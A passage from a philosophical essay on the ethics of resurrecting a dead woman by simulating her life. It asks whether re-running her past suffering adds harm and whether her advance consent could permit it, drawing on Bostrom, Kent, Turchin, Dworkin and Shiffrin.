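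That leaves whatever she concluded on the nineteenth night and never told anyone. Running the pain might help here if the re-run person is so like the original that she reaches the same conclusion, but nobody could check whether she had. Suppose the 30 days contained ten independent private decisions, each with the same odds as the toothache. Guessing would get all ten right about 3 times in 100, and running the pain about 11 times in 100. Even after 30 days of burning, Clara would most likely have an Anna who differed from the original on at least one of these decisions.

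### When pain is necessary

Of the available methods that are accurate enough, Clara should choose the one that causes the least total suffering, including any in failed attempts.

If two methods are both accurate enough and one causes less suffering, the extra suffering in the other isn't needed. So pain counts as necessary only if every less painful substitute would be too inaccurate.

The table gives three invented methods for dealing with the fire, with accuracy out of 100.

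| Method | Days of burning felt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the whole 30 days | 30 | 95 |
| Run 3 days and predict the rest | 3 | 93 |
| Predict everything | 0 | 90 |

If the minimum is 90, none of the burning is necessary. At 92, three days are necessary, and at 95 all thirty are. Raising the minimum from 93 to 95 therefore adds 27 days of agony, and calling the pain "necessary" hides that somebody chose the minimum.

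Necessary pain may still be wrong to inflict, because even the least painful method could be too painful to use. What counts as necessary also changes with technology. If a painless method is likely to exist in a century, Clara can store the records and wait. Anna is dead and won't notice the delay. Clara may not live to see her mother again, which is a real loss, but she would be avoiding it by making someone else burn.

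Who should decide how accurate a recreation must be? Turchin gives a simplified example in which only names matter. Bob wants his dead friend John Smith back but remembers only his first name and that his surname began with S. Any John S. would satisfy Bob, but John wants to come back as John Smith. Cannell leans towards Bob's standard. In the discussion under *Resurrection through simulation*, he says his knowledge of his grandfather would fill about a page, so it would be fairly easy to create someone who passed his personal test for being him. He thinks a recreated person only has to be fully consistent with the surviving evidence.

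By that standard, perhaps no pain is necessary. Anna's letters describe the fire, but a woman with suitable memories could have written them without going through it. The standard avoids suffering, but it protects Clara's interests better than Anna's, because Clara might be delighted with a woman who isn't her mother.

John's standard seems the better one, since the second life is supposed to be for Anna. It doesn't require an exact copy. Living people forget most of their days, and Anna would still have been Anna at 75 if she had forgotten a week in hospital. On the pattern view, the minimum accuracy should be whatever is needed to bring Anna back, and Clara shouldn't raise it out of curiosity or perfectionism, because Anna is the one who will be burned. On the continuity view, no level of accuracy would bring her back.

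### Computing backwards

Turchin mentions that the AI might run the simulation backwards, from known outcomes into the past. Cannell says that reversing the physics of the whole Earth, the most literal version, would be ridiculously impractical because it would need the exact state of every atom on the planet and every photon that has left it. He thinks even random guessing would probably use fewer resources.

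If somebody managed it, would the computation contain the pain? The computer would be updating a huge list of particle positions, and nothing in the program would be labelled "Anna". Tomasik's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* discusses a similar list running forwards. He comes to think it plausible that the larger pattern in the numbers is a mind, since real brains are also made of particles that follow simple rules, though he has trouble seeing a mind there at first.

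Reversing the order doesn't clearly change this. In a reversible calculation, each state fixes both the state before it and the state after it, so the states of Anna's brain depend on one another in the same way whichever end the computer starts from. Pain may exist only if the computer works out causes before effects, but nobody has a way to test this, and Clara would risk causing 30 days of agony by relying on it.

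Clara could more safely stop the rewind early. If Anna died ten years ago, Clara needs to rewind only ten years to reach the final state of Anna's mind. The computer never reaches the fire, which is another 35 years back. It still passes through those ten years of everyone else's life, including Clara's grief. Stopping early also doesn't work for a project like Turchin's, which aims to recover everybody. If Anna's grandmother died when Anna was six, the computer can reach her only by rewinding through Anna's time in the burns ward.

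### Inferring the final mind

Another option is to search directly for a mind that would have written Anna's letters and behaved as she did at 75. This avoids simulating the 75 years, but it may be extremely difficult. A commenter on Cannell's post pointed out that searching through all possible brains would never succeed, and that working out a neural network's connections from its inputs and outputs might be hard even with a better method. Cannell replied that the exact connection strengths don't matter much, because different brains do almost the same things with different wiring.

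More evidence would help. Another comment in the thread imagines a telescope built around the Sun, far beyond the planets, that would reconstruct history from old light scattered by interstellar dust. Even this telescope would at best show Anna's face and movements, not her thoughts on the nineteenth night.

The search could also cause more suffering than re-running the life. Arbital warns that an AI trying to understand an unhappy man might consider thousands or millions of versions of him, that these versions might suffer, and that discarding them might amount to killing them. If the simulator tests a million candidate Annas by making each one remember the fire for a minute, and they are conscious, that adds up to 694 days of distress. Remembering a burn is much less bad than being burned, but the search is no longer obviously the kinder method. Clara has to count the suffering in the search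 as well as any in the finished mind.

### Remembering pain that nobody felt

The remaining way to avoid the pain is to give the re-run Anna a memory of it, which needn't involve simulating any burning. She may be upset when she later recalls the ward, but she won't be in agony. However, the simulator has to decide what the memory should contain, and if the only way to find out is to run a detailed model of Anna in the ward, doing so will repeat the pain.

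Tomasik argues that because people can't tell which unconscious brain processes produced their conscious perceptions, it doesn't matter to them which ones did. Similarly, the re-run person at 41 couldn't tell whether her memory of the fire came from 30 days of burning or from an edit. This suggests that, from her point of view, she loses nothing when the simulator skips the pain. The pain could still have mattered, because someone who was actually burning would have felt it at the time.

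Deceiving her might still wrong her. Whether the memory is false depends partly on who she is. On the pattern view she is Anna, and Anna did burn for 30 days. Her memory was reconstructed from hospital records and letters, but its main content is true. Only details the simulator made up, such as what a nurse said on the ninth day, are false. On the continuity view she is a new person who never burned, so the memory is entirely false. But on that view, making the memory true would have meant burning a new person for 30 days, which is surely the greater wrong.

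Turchin already plans to teach people the truth in their second life, so Clara could reduce the deception then by telling the re-run person which memories the simulator supplied. That person might be upset to learn that she never went through something she was proud of surviving. She might also be relieved. A few people would rather have had the real pain, but Clara can't assume that Anna was one of them.

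Supplied memories can also wrong somebody else. Suppose Clara lowers the threshold to spare the child as well, so that the simulated Ben never hits his sister but she remembers that he did. On the continuity view, the sister will then grow up afraid of Ben because of something he never did.

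## A second run of suffering that has already happened

Some people think that running the burns a second time does no harm. Nobody can undo Anna's 30 days in the ward, so on this view a simulation only repeats pain that the world already contains. If they are right, Clara has no reason to skip the burns.

### Counting kinds of experience

A commenter on *Resurrection through simulation* argued that copies of historical suffering don't make it worse, by comparison with happiness. The commenter felt pretty happy at the time, but didn't think the world would be much better if a server somewhere ran a few hundred exact copies of that happy brain. On this view, only the kinds of experience that occur matter, so further copies of the same experience add nothing. People can still help the dead, on this view, by giving their suffering an end that they experience, such as a peaceful afterlife.

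The forum essay about computing the Earth's past backwards briefly makes the same defence, calling the suffering a moot point because people have already experienced it outside the simulation. It also argues that a long and happy afterlife would outweigh the pain anyway.

If the defence works, Clara can run all 75 years without making anything morally worse. Repeating Anna's happy days adds nothing good either, but the 1,000 years of second life count in full because they have never happened before.

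The words "already happened" make the defence sound stronger than it is. Nobody can reduce the original 30 days of suffering, but Clara is deciding whether to start a second run. If she does, a woman will be in agony while the simulation runs, and for that woman the pain won't be in the past. The commenter asked why the time at which a program runs should matter morally. Perhaps it doesn't, but then pain in the re-run matters as much as pain in the original life. The defence works only if two exactly similar pains count as one.

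### One experience or two

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, considers two brains in the same state, down to the atoms. Each would produce a certain pain on its own. The thesis he calls *Duplication* is that together they produce two separate experiences that feel the same, while *Unification* is the thesis that they produce only one. Bostrom leaves open whether there are one or two people, so the question of how many experiences there are arises even on the pattern view, where Anna might be a single person who has the same pain twice.

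He argues for duplication. If unification were true, torturing someone would add no pain to the world if an exact copy of the victim's brain state existed somewhere else. He finds this far-fetched. The universe may also be infinite, and if it is, chance processes will almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Under unification, nobody in such a universe could cause any pain or pleasure, because every possible experience would exist whatever anyone did.

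He also argues that unification would make measurements useless as evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang as about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, a few unlucky observers will measure 3.1 degrees by fluke. People can trust their own reading because correct readings are far more common than flukes. If unification is true, each exact kind of experience occurs only once, so flukes would be as common as correct readings.

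Bostrom also notes that, if unification is true, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first enters a state found nowhere else in space or time, and stop again at 10:34. He includes brains that existed millions of years ago, so the example applies to Anna. The re-run person would add no experience to the world while she matched the original, and would start adding it when she first had a thought that the original never had. It is hard to believe that her pain could depend on whether her thoughts had occurred before.

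The philosopher Zuboff (1990) defends the opposing view, that two identical brains share a single experience. Suppose your brain and an identical one lie at opposite ends of an operating table and receive identical signals. A researcher swaps a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the other, and continues until all the matter has changed places. As Bostrom reconstructs the argument, you didn't move at any step, yet you finish at the other end of the table, so you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that there were two streams of experience throughout, one for each lump of brain. This seems right, because there are still two pains even if the swaps make it puzzling which person is where.

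When another reader referred the commenter to Bostrom, the commenter didn't really deny that the experience happens twice, but doubted that the second instance matters. The argument about evidence doesn't count against this moral version of the defence. The argument about an infinite universe still does, because if every kind of experience already exists somewhere, no one can make anything better or worse. The commenter was willing to consider that conclusion, but also suggested that what matters may be the proportion of futures in which suffering has been relieved. That seems to require counting again, since a proportion depends on how many futures there are of each sort.

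The moral version is also hard to accept when someone repeats the suffering for fun. Suppose a stranger steals Clara's files. A thousand times, for fun, he runs only the 30 days in the burns ward, exactly as they happened, and deletes the woman at the end. If repeated suffering adds nothing, he has made nothing worse, and we can criticize him only for having a nasty character. But he has surely wronged the woman, who begged the nurses for help in every run.

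### Partial and unreliable copies

Bostrom then asks when one mind becomes two. He imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a simulated mind. An engineer splits every wire and component lengthwise and puts insulation between the halves, which leaves two computers running the same program. Bostrom thinks the second experience appears when the insulation goes in, because each half can then carry on independently if something changes in the other, which isn't true of halves separated only by an imaginary line.

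If the engineer insulates only a large part of the circuit, and only for a while, then only part of the experience occurs twice. This could matter in practice, because a careful simulator might run two machines side by side to catch errors. If duplication is true, Clara would double the pain of Anna's burns by running a backup machine throughout. If she ran the backup only on the third day, she would double only that day's pain.

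*Functionalism and the Number of Minds* raises a difficulty for this kind of counting. Functionalism is the view that a mind is anything whose parts work together in the right way. Given two duplicate minds, someone could treat each pair of matching parts as one part of a third system, which would then seem to be a third mind. Bostrom's test suggests that this system isn't an additional mind, since it can't do anything independently of the other two, but the puzzle shows that checking for the right structure isn't enough to count minds.

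Bostrom also considers a computer with unreliable parts. Each part usually gives the right output, and on one run they all happen to do so. The run would produce a full experience if the parts were perfectly reliable, and none if their outputs were random, even if the sequence of outputs happened to be the same. Bostrom finds a sharp cut-off between these extremes implausible. He suggests that the quantity of experience falls gradually as the parts become less reliable, while its quality stays the same, so a machine might produce 0.85 of a mind. The pain would feel just as bad, but there would be less of it, in the sense that there is less pain when one person suffers than when two do. On such a machine, Anna's 30 days of burning would amount to 25.5 days' worth.

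Bostrom argues that this also weakens Chalmers's neuron-replacement argument that the emulation has feelings. That argument relied on how odd it would be for Anna's pain to fade without her noticing. If only the quantity of pain fell, the pain would feel the same to her, so she would have nothing to notice. He doesn't claim that the emulation lacks feelings.

### Many copies of a good life

In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) asks a similar question about happy lives. Alice is 21 and dying of a disease that has not affected her brain. Scientists can scan it and let her live on in a rich simulated world. They could run her simulated life N times, all at once or one after another, or scan N different people and run one life for each. All the lives are equally good, and nobody outside observes them. Every run of Alice's life uses the same random numbers, so the runs are identical.

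If each life has value V and the values simply add up, N runs of Alice and N different lives are both worth N × V. Copying Alice would probably take fewer resources, because it needs only one scan, but Kent finds it hard to believe that a billion identical Alices would be as good as a billion different people. He distinguishes *replication inferiority*, the view that N runs of Alice are worth less than N different lives, from *replication futility*, the view that they are worth no more than one run. He doesn't settle on either, though he says that if somebody promised him an extra year of life, he would feel at best muted gratitude for a further promise to repeat that year elsewhere. He sees no reason to care whether the runs happen at the same time or one after another.

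The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that being replaced by two duplicates would be about as good as ordinary survival, even though the duplicates would together live twice as many years. Kent takes this to suggest that Parfit leaned towards replication futility, but is surprised that Parfit never explained why the extra years should matter so little.

Kent's experiment shows that the number of experiences and their total value are separate questions. Someone can accept that every Alice has her own experiences and still think the later runs add nothing to the total value. So Bostrom's claim about duplication and the commenter's claim about value could both be true.

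But the lives Kent considers are all good, and his reasons for preferring different people don't carry over easily to pain. One is that a varied universe is more interesting, but people in agony suffer no less because their universe is dull. Another is that it seems unfair to give Alice N lives while other people get none. If fairness matters, it also counts against giving one person the same agony N times. It is therefore consistent to think that repeated agony adds a great deal of harm even if repeated joy adds little value.

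### Anna's second fire would be different

Even if an exact repetition were harmless, Clara couldn't produce one. Her records have gaps, so the simulated nurses will say things the real nurses never said, and the simulated person will have thoughts at night that the original never had.

Whether this pain counts as new depends on how similar two experiences must be to count as the same kind. If they must match exactly, almost all of the re-run person's suffering is new, and the defence covers hardly any of it. If both need only be agony from burns, that kind of pain has already happened many times, and setting fire to a stranger tomorrow would add nothing either. For the defence to work, the standard must fall somewhere between these.

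Kent supposes that the copies of Alice contain tiny glitches, such as a dot in her visual field that is briefly the wrong shade. He argues that if an exact copy adds no value, a copy with a few such glitches can add very little. By the same reasoning, a second run of Anna's fire that almost matched the first would add only a little pain.

The glitches he imagines have no lasting effects, but the gaps in Anna's records could hide a friendship or a change of heart. Kent also worries that the principle might imply that living people with similar lives are worth less as a group, so he suggests treating any two present-day humans as infinitely different for practical purposes. If two patients in neighbouring beds each count in full, however alike their pain, it isn't obvious why the re-run person should count for much less. A defender can reply that she is far closer to the original than one patient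 is to another. That might justify giving her suffering less weight, but Clara couldn't work out how much less, because she can't check the match where records are missing. The reduction also wouldn't apply to any extra pain from a failed attempt.

The defence also implies, oddly, that Clara should run the fire at full strength, as accurately as she can. Blunting it might make Anna's later life differ from the original, and any pain she felt after that would be new, which is the only kind the defence counts.

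### Turchin's cure for past suffering

The commenter wanted to increase the proportion of futures in which suffering has been relieved. Turchin proposed a way to do this in a forum post, *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an enormous scale, and indexical uncertainty is not knowing which of several identical observers you are. He once heard screams from a burning house at night, and wanted to know whether anything could still be done about pain like that. Applied to Anna, his first version works as follows:

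1. Anna is in agony at some instant on the nineteenth night.
2. A benevolent AI, possibly in another universe, makes 1,000 exact copies of her mind at that instant.
3. There are now 1,001 minds in the same state. Turchin assumes that each should reason as if it were a random pick from the group, so each should be 99.9 per cent confident that it is one of the AI's copies.
4. The AI lets the pain of its copies fade, then gives them happy lives.
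5. The original Anna goes on to the next instant of pain, and the AI repeats the procedure.

At every painful instant, then, Anna could expect to be out of the ward almost immediately. Even making one copy at a time would be enough, because each round halves her chance of still being there, to 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds.

The procedure depends on a strong form of the pattern view, in which a later moment belongs to Anna if it is similar enough to follow from her present one, even if no continuous process links the two. On the continuity view, the original Anna is certain to stay in the ward, and the AI has created 1,000 new people in agony.

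Turchin admitted that his method would multiply the total suffering by 1,000. He hoped to discount this by arguing that a tenth of a second of intense pain is bearable because it passes quickly. A commenter answered that a tenth of a second of pain is about a tenth as bad as a second of it. People bear brief pain better when they expect it to end, but an exact copy of Anna expects whatever Anna expected, and a copy that knew relief was coming wouldn't be exact. To cover all 30 days this way, the AI would need about 26 billion copies, each in agony for a tenth of a second. Their suffering would total 30,000 days, or about 82 years.

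Turchin needs exact copies to count separately when Anna works out where she is likely to be, so it would be strange for him to reply that they add no suffering. If unification is true, the copies have only one experience between them at that instant, and it is unclear where odds of 1,000 to 1 would come from.

In a later paper, *Back to the Future*, Turchin says that his peers "correctly rejected" the first version. In the new version, the AI instead copies the moment just after the pain. In his example, a patient is dying of cancer at midnight. One second later, the AI creates 1,000 copies of her, who remember the pain of an instant ago but no longer feel it, and tells them they are cured.

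This version needn't create any new suffering, but it is doubtful whether it cures the original suffering. The original Anna still goes through all 30 days and remembers them for another 35 years. In the discussion of his post, Turchin conceded that the AI can't reduce the number of suffering moments and can only provide a way out of each. A critic there saw no advantage over creating happy people and, if it improved their lives, making them believe they had just been rescued. On Turchin's view of identity there is a difference, because the rescued women really are continuations of Anna, though the woman who stays in the ward is one too.

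The AI also has to know what Anna would remember, and finding out by simulating her life would repeat the burning. Turchin avoids this by having AIs in many universes generate minds at random until they have covered every possible one. He says the same procedure would both cure past suffering and resurrect the dead. He also warns that a mistake could cause the suffering the plan is meant to prevent, and that nobody should make an AI carry it out until the AI has proved benevolent and can judge the plan for itself.

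## A person who asks in advance to be re-run

If a second fire would hurt somebody, Clara needs to justify it, and the most obvious justification is that Anna agreed. Suppose that at 70, thirty years after the fire, Anna recorded everything she could about her life and left a signed request for Clara to run Anna's life again from birth, with the beatings and the burns at full strength, and then give her the second life.

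### People who already record themselves

A few people already collect data about themselves so that a future superintelligent AI can rebuild their minds. Turchin (2018) gives instructions for this in *Digital Immortality* and calls it plan C, in case life extension and freezing the body both fail. His programme begins with existing files, a DNA test and an honest autobiography, then adds personality tests, interviews with friends and recordings of brain activity, if possible while the person draws. Among childhood memories, he would probably record the most traumatic first, because they do so much to form a person. Vice reported on Turchin's sessions with the neuroscientist Igor Trapeznikov, who said he had carried a recorder since 2007. Turchin guessed in 2018 that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide had ever been interested in the idea.

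Few of the programme's participants can have asked for their lives to be re-run. Turchin mentions simulating history as one method among several and leaves the choice of method to the superintelligence. Someone who writes a memoir and stores some DNA has agreed to come back somehow, but hasn't thereby agreed to 30 days of burning, just as someone who books an appointment with a surgeon hasn't agreed to an amputation. Many may not want an exact copy, since on the last day of the programme participants describe an idealised version of themselves, partly to tell the AI how to improve them.

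In *Sideloading*, Turchin and Sitelew (2024) describe a cruder method that works now. A person gives a language model a very long description of themselves and corrects its answers until it responds as they would. Turchin's model of himself took about a month, and he estimates that it gets 70 per cent of the facts and 20 per cent of his manner right. Turchin and Sitelew write that anyone who agrees to the process is always agreeing to experiments on themselves, and suggest that it may suit people who want to be immortal "at any cost and in any form". In practice, this has meant lost privacy and many deleted versions. Although they are almost certain that present models feel no pain, they advise testing them only in mild situations, such as a phone call from a friend on an ordinary day.

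So Anna's request goes well beyond what these people do. Her recordings also weaken the case for granting it in full, because if she recorded what she concluded on the nineteenth night in the ward, the simulator can learn it without burning anyone.

### Nietzsche's test

Turchin calls the willingness to relive one's suffering for an exact copy *amor fati*, a phrase he borrowed from Friedrich Nietzsche. In *The Gay Science* (1882), Nietzsche imagines a demon who tells you that you will have to live your life again countless times, with every pain and joy in the same order. He asks whether you would curse the demon or welcome the news. To welcome it, you would have to want your life to have been exactly as it was.

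Turchin offers 1,000 good years in return for the fire, whereas the demon promises only the same life again. Someone who accepts Turchin's offer may therefore hate her fate and simply think the good years are worth the fire.

Nietzsche's test also concerns only a person's attitude, since the demon doesn't ask for permission. Anna might love her whole life, including its scars, without permitting anyone to scar her again, and a patient may loathe chemotherapy and still consent to it. So amor fati is neither necessary nor sufficient for consent, and is at most evidence about it. If Anna had spoken warmly of her life for years, Clara would have less reason to suspect that Anna signed in a passing mood or to please her daughter.

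### Why Anna's agreement might be enough

People may accept terrible pain to live. Burn patients agree to skin grafts, and cancer patients to treatments that make them sick for months. Their consent lifts the surgeon's duty not to cut them open, and few people think anyone else should be able to overrule them.

If the re-run person is Anna, she seems entitled to make the same choice. Each day of burning would give her about 33 years of second life, a far better trade-off than most patients get. She has also burned before, so she knows what she is agreeing to.

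Anna may not remember the pain as well as she thinks. Redelmeier and Kahneman, in *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments* (1996), found that patients judged a past procedure mainly by its worst moment and its last few minutes, and hardly at all by how long it lasted. At 70, Anna may have a fair idea of how bad the pain was but not of what 30 days of it were like. This is a reason for her to think hard before signing, but it can't invalidate her consent, since most patients know less about what they are consenting to.

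Anna's consent covers only one repeat of the pain she had already felt, not the extra pain of faulty or failed attempts. She could also agree to risk that extra pain, but Clara would have to describe the risks to her first, and Anna couldn't accept them on behalf of a version too badly damaged to count as her.

### Whose consent it is

Turchin and Sitelew offer a simple rule for self-models: "Your consent is also the sideload's consent if it is similar to you."

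Similarity doesn't seem to be the right test of whether one person can consent for another. If one identical twin agrees to an operation, the surgeon has learned something about what the other would probably say, but he still has to ask her before operating on her, because consent has to come from the person whose body it is.

The paper also reports that Turchin asked his model whether, if it were now only a digital copy, it would agree to continue the experiments. It agreed on the first try. But its instructions were to answer as Turchin would, so the reply is a prediction of what he would say, made by a model that he estimates captures a fifth of his manner. It is poor evidence of any wishes the model itself may have.

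The similarity rule would in any case fail for the childhood years of a re-run. Turchin proposes two standards for calling a copy the same person. The strict one allows no more difference from the original than a night's sleep makes, and the mild one allows as much as forgetting the past year would make. The mind Clara obtains at the end might meet the mild standard. But a re-run begins with a baby, and the girl Ben beats has almost none of the memories of the woman who signed.

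A defender of the pattern view can answer that the original Anna at six was just as unlike the original Anna at 70, yet they were the same person because many small changes connected them. By the same reasoning, the re-run girl is Anna too. Even if that is right, it isn't clear that a woman of 70 can consent for herself at six. People often make choices that bind their later selves, but nobody has had to decide whether they may bind an earlier one, because nobody could affect the past.

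The closest familiar case is probably a mother who consents to painful treatment for her daughter. She may do this only if the treatment is in the girl's interest and nothing gentler would work. If Anna's authority over the simulated girl is like a mother's, her willingness to take the beatings again isn't enough to justify them. Clara must leave them out if she can reproduce their effects well enough without them, even though Anna asked for them at full strength. Anna has a much better claim to decide about the burns, which happen to an adult.

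On the continuity view, Anna can decide about neither. Chomanski points out that an emulated mind can't accept or reject its own creation, whereas airline passengers choose to put their lives in other people's hands. Anna's request is like the passengers' choice if the pattern view is right, because she is the person who will be re-run. On the continuity view, she has chosen for someone else, who had no chance to agree or refuse before the simulation began.

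Chomanski adds that if emulation preserves identity, people could protect themselves by signing contracts with agencies beforehand to look after their emulated lives. Anna would be wise to do this, since Clara badly wants her mother back and may be slow to stop a run that is going wrong. But to protect new emulated people, he relies on their ability to leave a bad agency for a better one, and the re-run person can't do that because she doesn't know she has an agency.

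### A consent she cannot withdraw

The re-run person will be awake for 30 days and can't cancel the agreement, which she has never heard of. Volunteers in medical research can normally leave whenever they like. A patient under anaesthetic can't change her mind halfway through an operation, but she feels nothing during it.

Telling her what will happen would make the simulation less accurate, because a girl who knew she would burn at 40 and then wake to 1,000 good years would grow up afraid of fire and much less afraid of death. Turchin and Sitelew face the same difficulty with their models. They think a model that learns what it is becomes a different entity, but that keeping the truth from it is deceptive.

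When the re-run person begs the nurses to make it stop, she is not quite withdrawing consent, because she is asking for relief from pain rather than revoking a document. Anna had begged too before she signed, so she could foresee that the re-run person would. But that doesn't entitle Clara to ignore the begging, because it is the only protest the re-run person can make, and Clara, unlike the original nurses, could end the pain at once.

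If the simulation is accurate, the re-run person will also reach 70, record her life and sign the same request. Her signature comes 30 years too late to give Clara the missing consent to the fire, and it may not be free. Turchin's simulator steers each life towards its known outcomes, and Anna's signature is one of them. If the re-run person were about to refuse, the simulator would correct this as an error.

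### Asking and then erasing the question

Clara may have a way to ask in time. She can't let the re-run person remember the question, but she could erase it afterwards:

1. On the night before the fire, the simulator saves the state of the re-run person's mind.
2. The simulation continues from that state in a quiet room, where Clara explains everything, shows her the request and asks whether she still agrees.
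3. If she agrees, the simulator restores the saved state and the fire goes ahead. She remembers nothing of the conversation.
4. If she refuses, the simulator doesn't run the fire.

This erases about an hour of someone's life, which matters, but much less than 30 days of burning. The woman who answers is then an hour away from the woman who will burn, instead of 30 years. Clara could also ask again on the third morning, with the pain switched off, to give the re-run person a real chance to withdraw.

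The procedure would be easy to abuse. Clara could erase every refusal and try new wording until she got a yes, so the first refusal has to be final. The news might also be too shocking for anyone to think clearly. Turchin and Sitelew write that telling Turchin's model what it was "didn't go easily", and that a claim of resurrection overwhelms a model, which then falls back on science-fiction clichés. A real woman might need weeks in the quiet room, all of which Clara would then erase.

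Refusing need not deprive the re-run person of her second life, since Clara could start it at that point, at 40. On the pattern view, this would bring Anna back without the burns, but also without the 35 years that followed them. Clara would have little right to complain about losing the mother she knew in later life.

An adult can withdraw even from an accurate simulation, as long as the simulator is willing to pause and lose the work if she says no. Withdrawal remains impossible for the child, because a six-year-old can't weigh 1,000 years against a beating, however carefully Clara explains it.

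### Dworkin and Dresser on dementia

Medical ethicists have long debated whether an earlier decision should override what a person wants later. The question arises with advance directives, which are instructions people write for a time when they can no longer decide about their own treatment.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. He supposes that, years before, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness. He thinks that if she now catches pneumonia, doctors should let her die. On his view, people care about the shape and meaning of their life as a whole as well as how their experiences feel. He calls these broader interests critical interests, and thinks a competent person is entitled to settle them in advance.

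Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, disagrees in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). Margo enjoys her life now, and Dresser doesn't think doctors should sacrifice her for values she no longer holds. Healthy people who sign directives also know little about what dementia will be like for them, and they lose the chance to change their minds. If the disease has destroyed enough of Margo's memory and character, she may not even be the person who signed.

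Dworkin's position supports Anna's request. She may care a great deal that the life she continues is the one she had, including the fire, and she isn't necessarily wrong to care just because the time in the ward is unbearable. But the re-run person has to endure that time, and Dresser's position supports giving weight to their pain, which is just as bad even if someone consented to it in advance.

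But Dworkin gives Clara less support than he first seems to. He lets the directive govern because Margo has lost the ability to make that kind of decision. At 40, the re-run person has that ability and lacks only the information, which Clara is keeping from her. If a competent adult's latest decision replaces her earlier ones, Dworkin's argument is a reason to ask her in the quiet room and accept her answer.

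The cases also differ because Margo is already in her bed and doctors have to decide what to do with her, even if they decide to do nothing, whereas no re-run person suffers if Clara does nothing.

### Ulysses at the mast

Some people ask others in advance to ignore their later protests. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast and not release him however much he begged. Some psychiatric patients make similar agreements, known as Ulysses contracts. A woman with bipolar disorder might, while well, ask her doctors to treat her during her next manic episode even if she refuses.

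These contracts give us good reason to doubt that a present protest must always be obeyed. They are easiest to defend when the person protests during a temporary loss of judgement, will soon recover, and can then cancel the contract for next time. The re-run person also protests during a temporary crisis, and will later be able to judge what Clara did.

However, her judgement about the pain isn't impaired, and she may well be right that it is unbearable. She doesn't know about the reward, but that is a reason to explain it to her rather than to bind her. The ropes also did Ulysses little harm and kept him from drowning, whereas Anna asks Clara not to stop the agony itself. Ulysses also knew throughout that he had given the order.

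Even if the re-run person might wake into her second life and thank Clara, her thanks wouldn't prove that Clara had been entitled to go ahead. In 1973, an explosion in Texas burned Dax Cowart over most of his body, and his doctors kept treating him although he begged them to stop. He survived, became a lawyer and came to enjoy his life, yet he maintained that they had been wrong to override him. Clara's case for going ahead is stronger than his doctors' was, because Anna agreed to the re-run, whereas Cowart refused treatment. But his example shows that people can be glad of a result and still object to how others brought it about.

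### What the request permits Clara to do

If the pattern view is right, Anna's request does much to make the burns permissible, and fresh consent on the night before the fire would do more. If the continuity view is right, her request permits nothing. Consent given in the quiet room would still count, because it would come from the person who will burn, but it wouldn't cover her creation or her childhood.

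Clara doesn't know which view is right. Turchin and Chernyakov recommend keeping as much as possible that might matter to identity, and not rejecting a method of resurrection because it conflicts with present intuitions, since future science or a superintelligent AI may settle the question. This is sensible advice about storing Anna's diaries and DNA, which hurts nobody, but much worse advice about running her life. If Clara thinks the two views are equally likely, running it would mean taking an even chance of raising a stranger to be burned without the stranger's consent. She would do better to keep the archive and wait.

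Turchin and Sitelew also say that nobody may call a model "almost my copy" when things go well and "just a computer program" when they go wrong. Similarly, Clara can't count the re-run person as Anna when she relies on Anna's signed request and as someone new when that person suffers.

Even if Anna's consent is valid, it permits Clara to run the simulation but doesn't oblige her to, just as a signed consent form doesn't oblige a surgeon to operate. Similarly, in English law, a valid advance refusal of treatment binds doctors, but an advance request for treatment generally doesn't. Clara may think the run too risky, or find that she can't bear to watch. She may also have duties that Anna can't waive, such as those to everyone else in the simulation.

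If Clara promised her mother, Anna, that she would re-run her life, she could take on a duty that Anna's consent alone could not give her. That duty might be hard to escape, since only Anna could release her from it and Anna is dead. But a promise to hurt somebody binds only if that person's claim not to be hurt no longer holds, so on the continuity view Clara had no right to make the promise. On the pattern view, the promise could bind her to try, but it would lapse as soon as the re-run person said no.

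## A person who left no instructions, or who refused

Nearly everyone who has died never heard of life re-runs, so they neither asked for one nor refused. Suppose the same is true of Anna.

### Consent that doctors presume

Surgeons operate without consent when an ambulance brings in somebody who is unconscious and bleeding. A common explanation is presumed consent, which lets the surgeon act as if the patient had agreed because almost anyone in that state would. English law relies on the patient's best interests instead, but the limits are similar. The surgeon may operate without consent only if the patient can't answer, the treatment can't wait until she can, and he knows of no refusal, and he may do only what the emergency requires. Once she is awake and able to decide, he needs her consent for any further treatment.

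Clara can't ask Anna either, and knows of no refusal. But Anna's case isn't urgent. A bleeding patient has perhaps an hour, while Anna's records will last, and a later century may have a gentler method. Clara can also pause the simulation on the night before the fire and ask the re-run person for consent. A surgeon who could safely wake his patient to ask her, but didn't, would have a poor excuse for presuming her answer. So presumed consent could cover at most the years before the re-run person is old enough to decide, which include the beatings.

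Some countries presume consent even when there is no emergency. Since 2020, England has treated most adults as willing to donate their organs after death unless they opt out. This seems fair partly because the government publicised the change and the law exempts people who were unable to understand it for a long time before they died. Nobody told Anna that her silence would count as agreement to burn again in a simulation. Unlike the simulation, taking organs after death causes the donor no pain.

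### Shiffrin on harm without consent

The surgeon is also saving his patient from something worse, which Clara may not be doing. In 1999 the philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued that we may generally cause someone a lesser harm without their consent to spare them a greater one, but not merely to give them a benefit.

Shiffrin was writing about children. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes, *Seana Shiffrin, 'Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm'*, use the example of Jimmy, whose life is worth living despite a painful, untreatable condition that he couldn't have been born without. Most people would say he can't claim damages for his birth, because he is glad to be alive. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg compared holding the parents liable to suing a rescuer who breaks your arm while pulling you out of the water.

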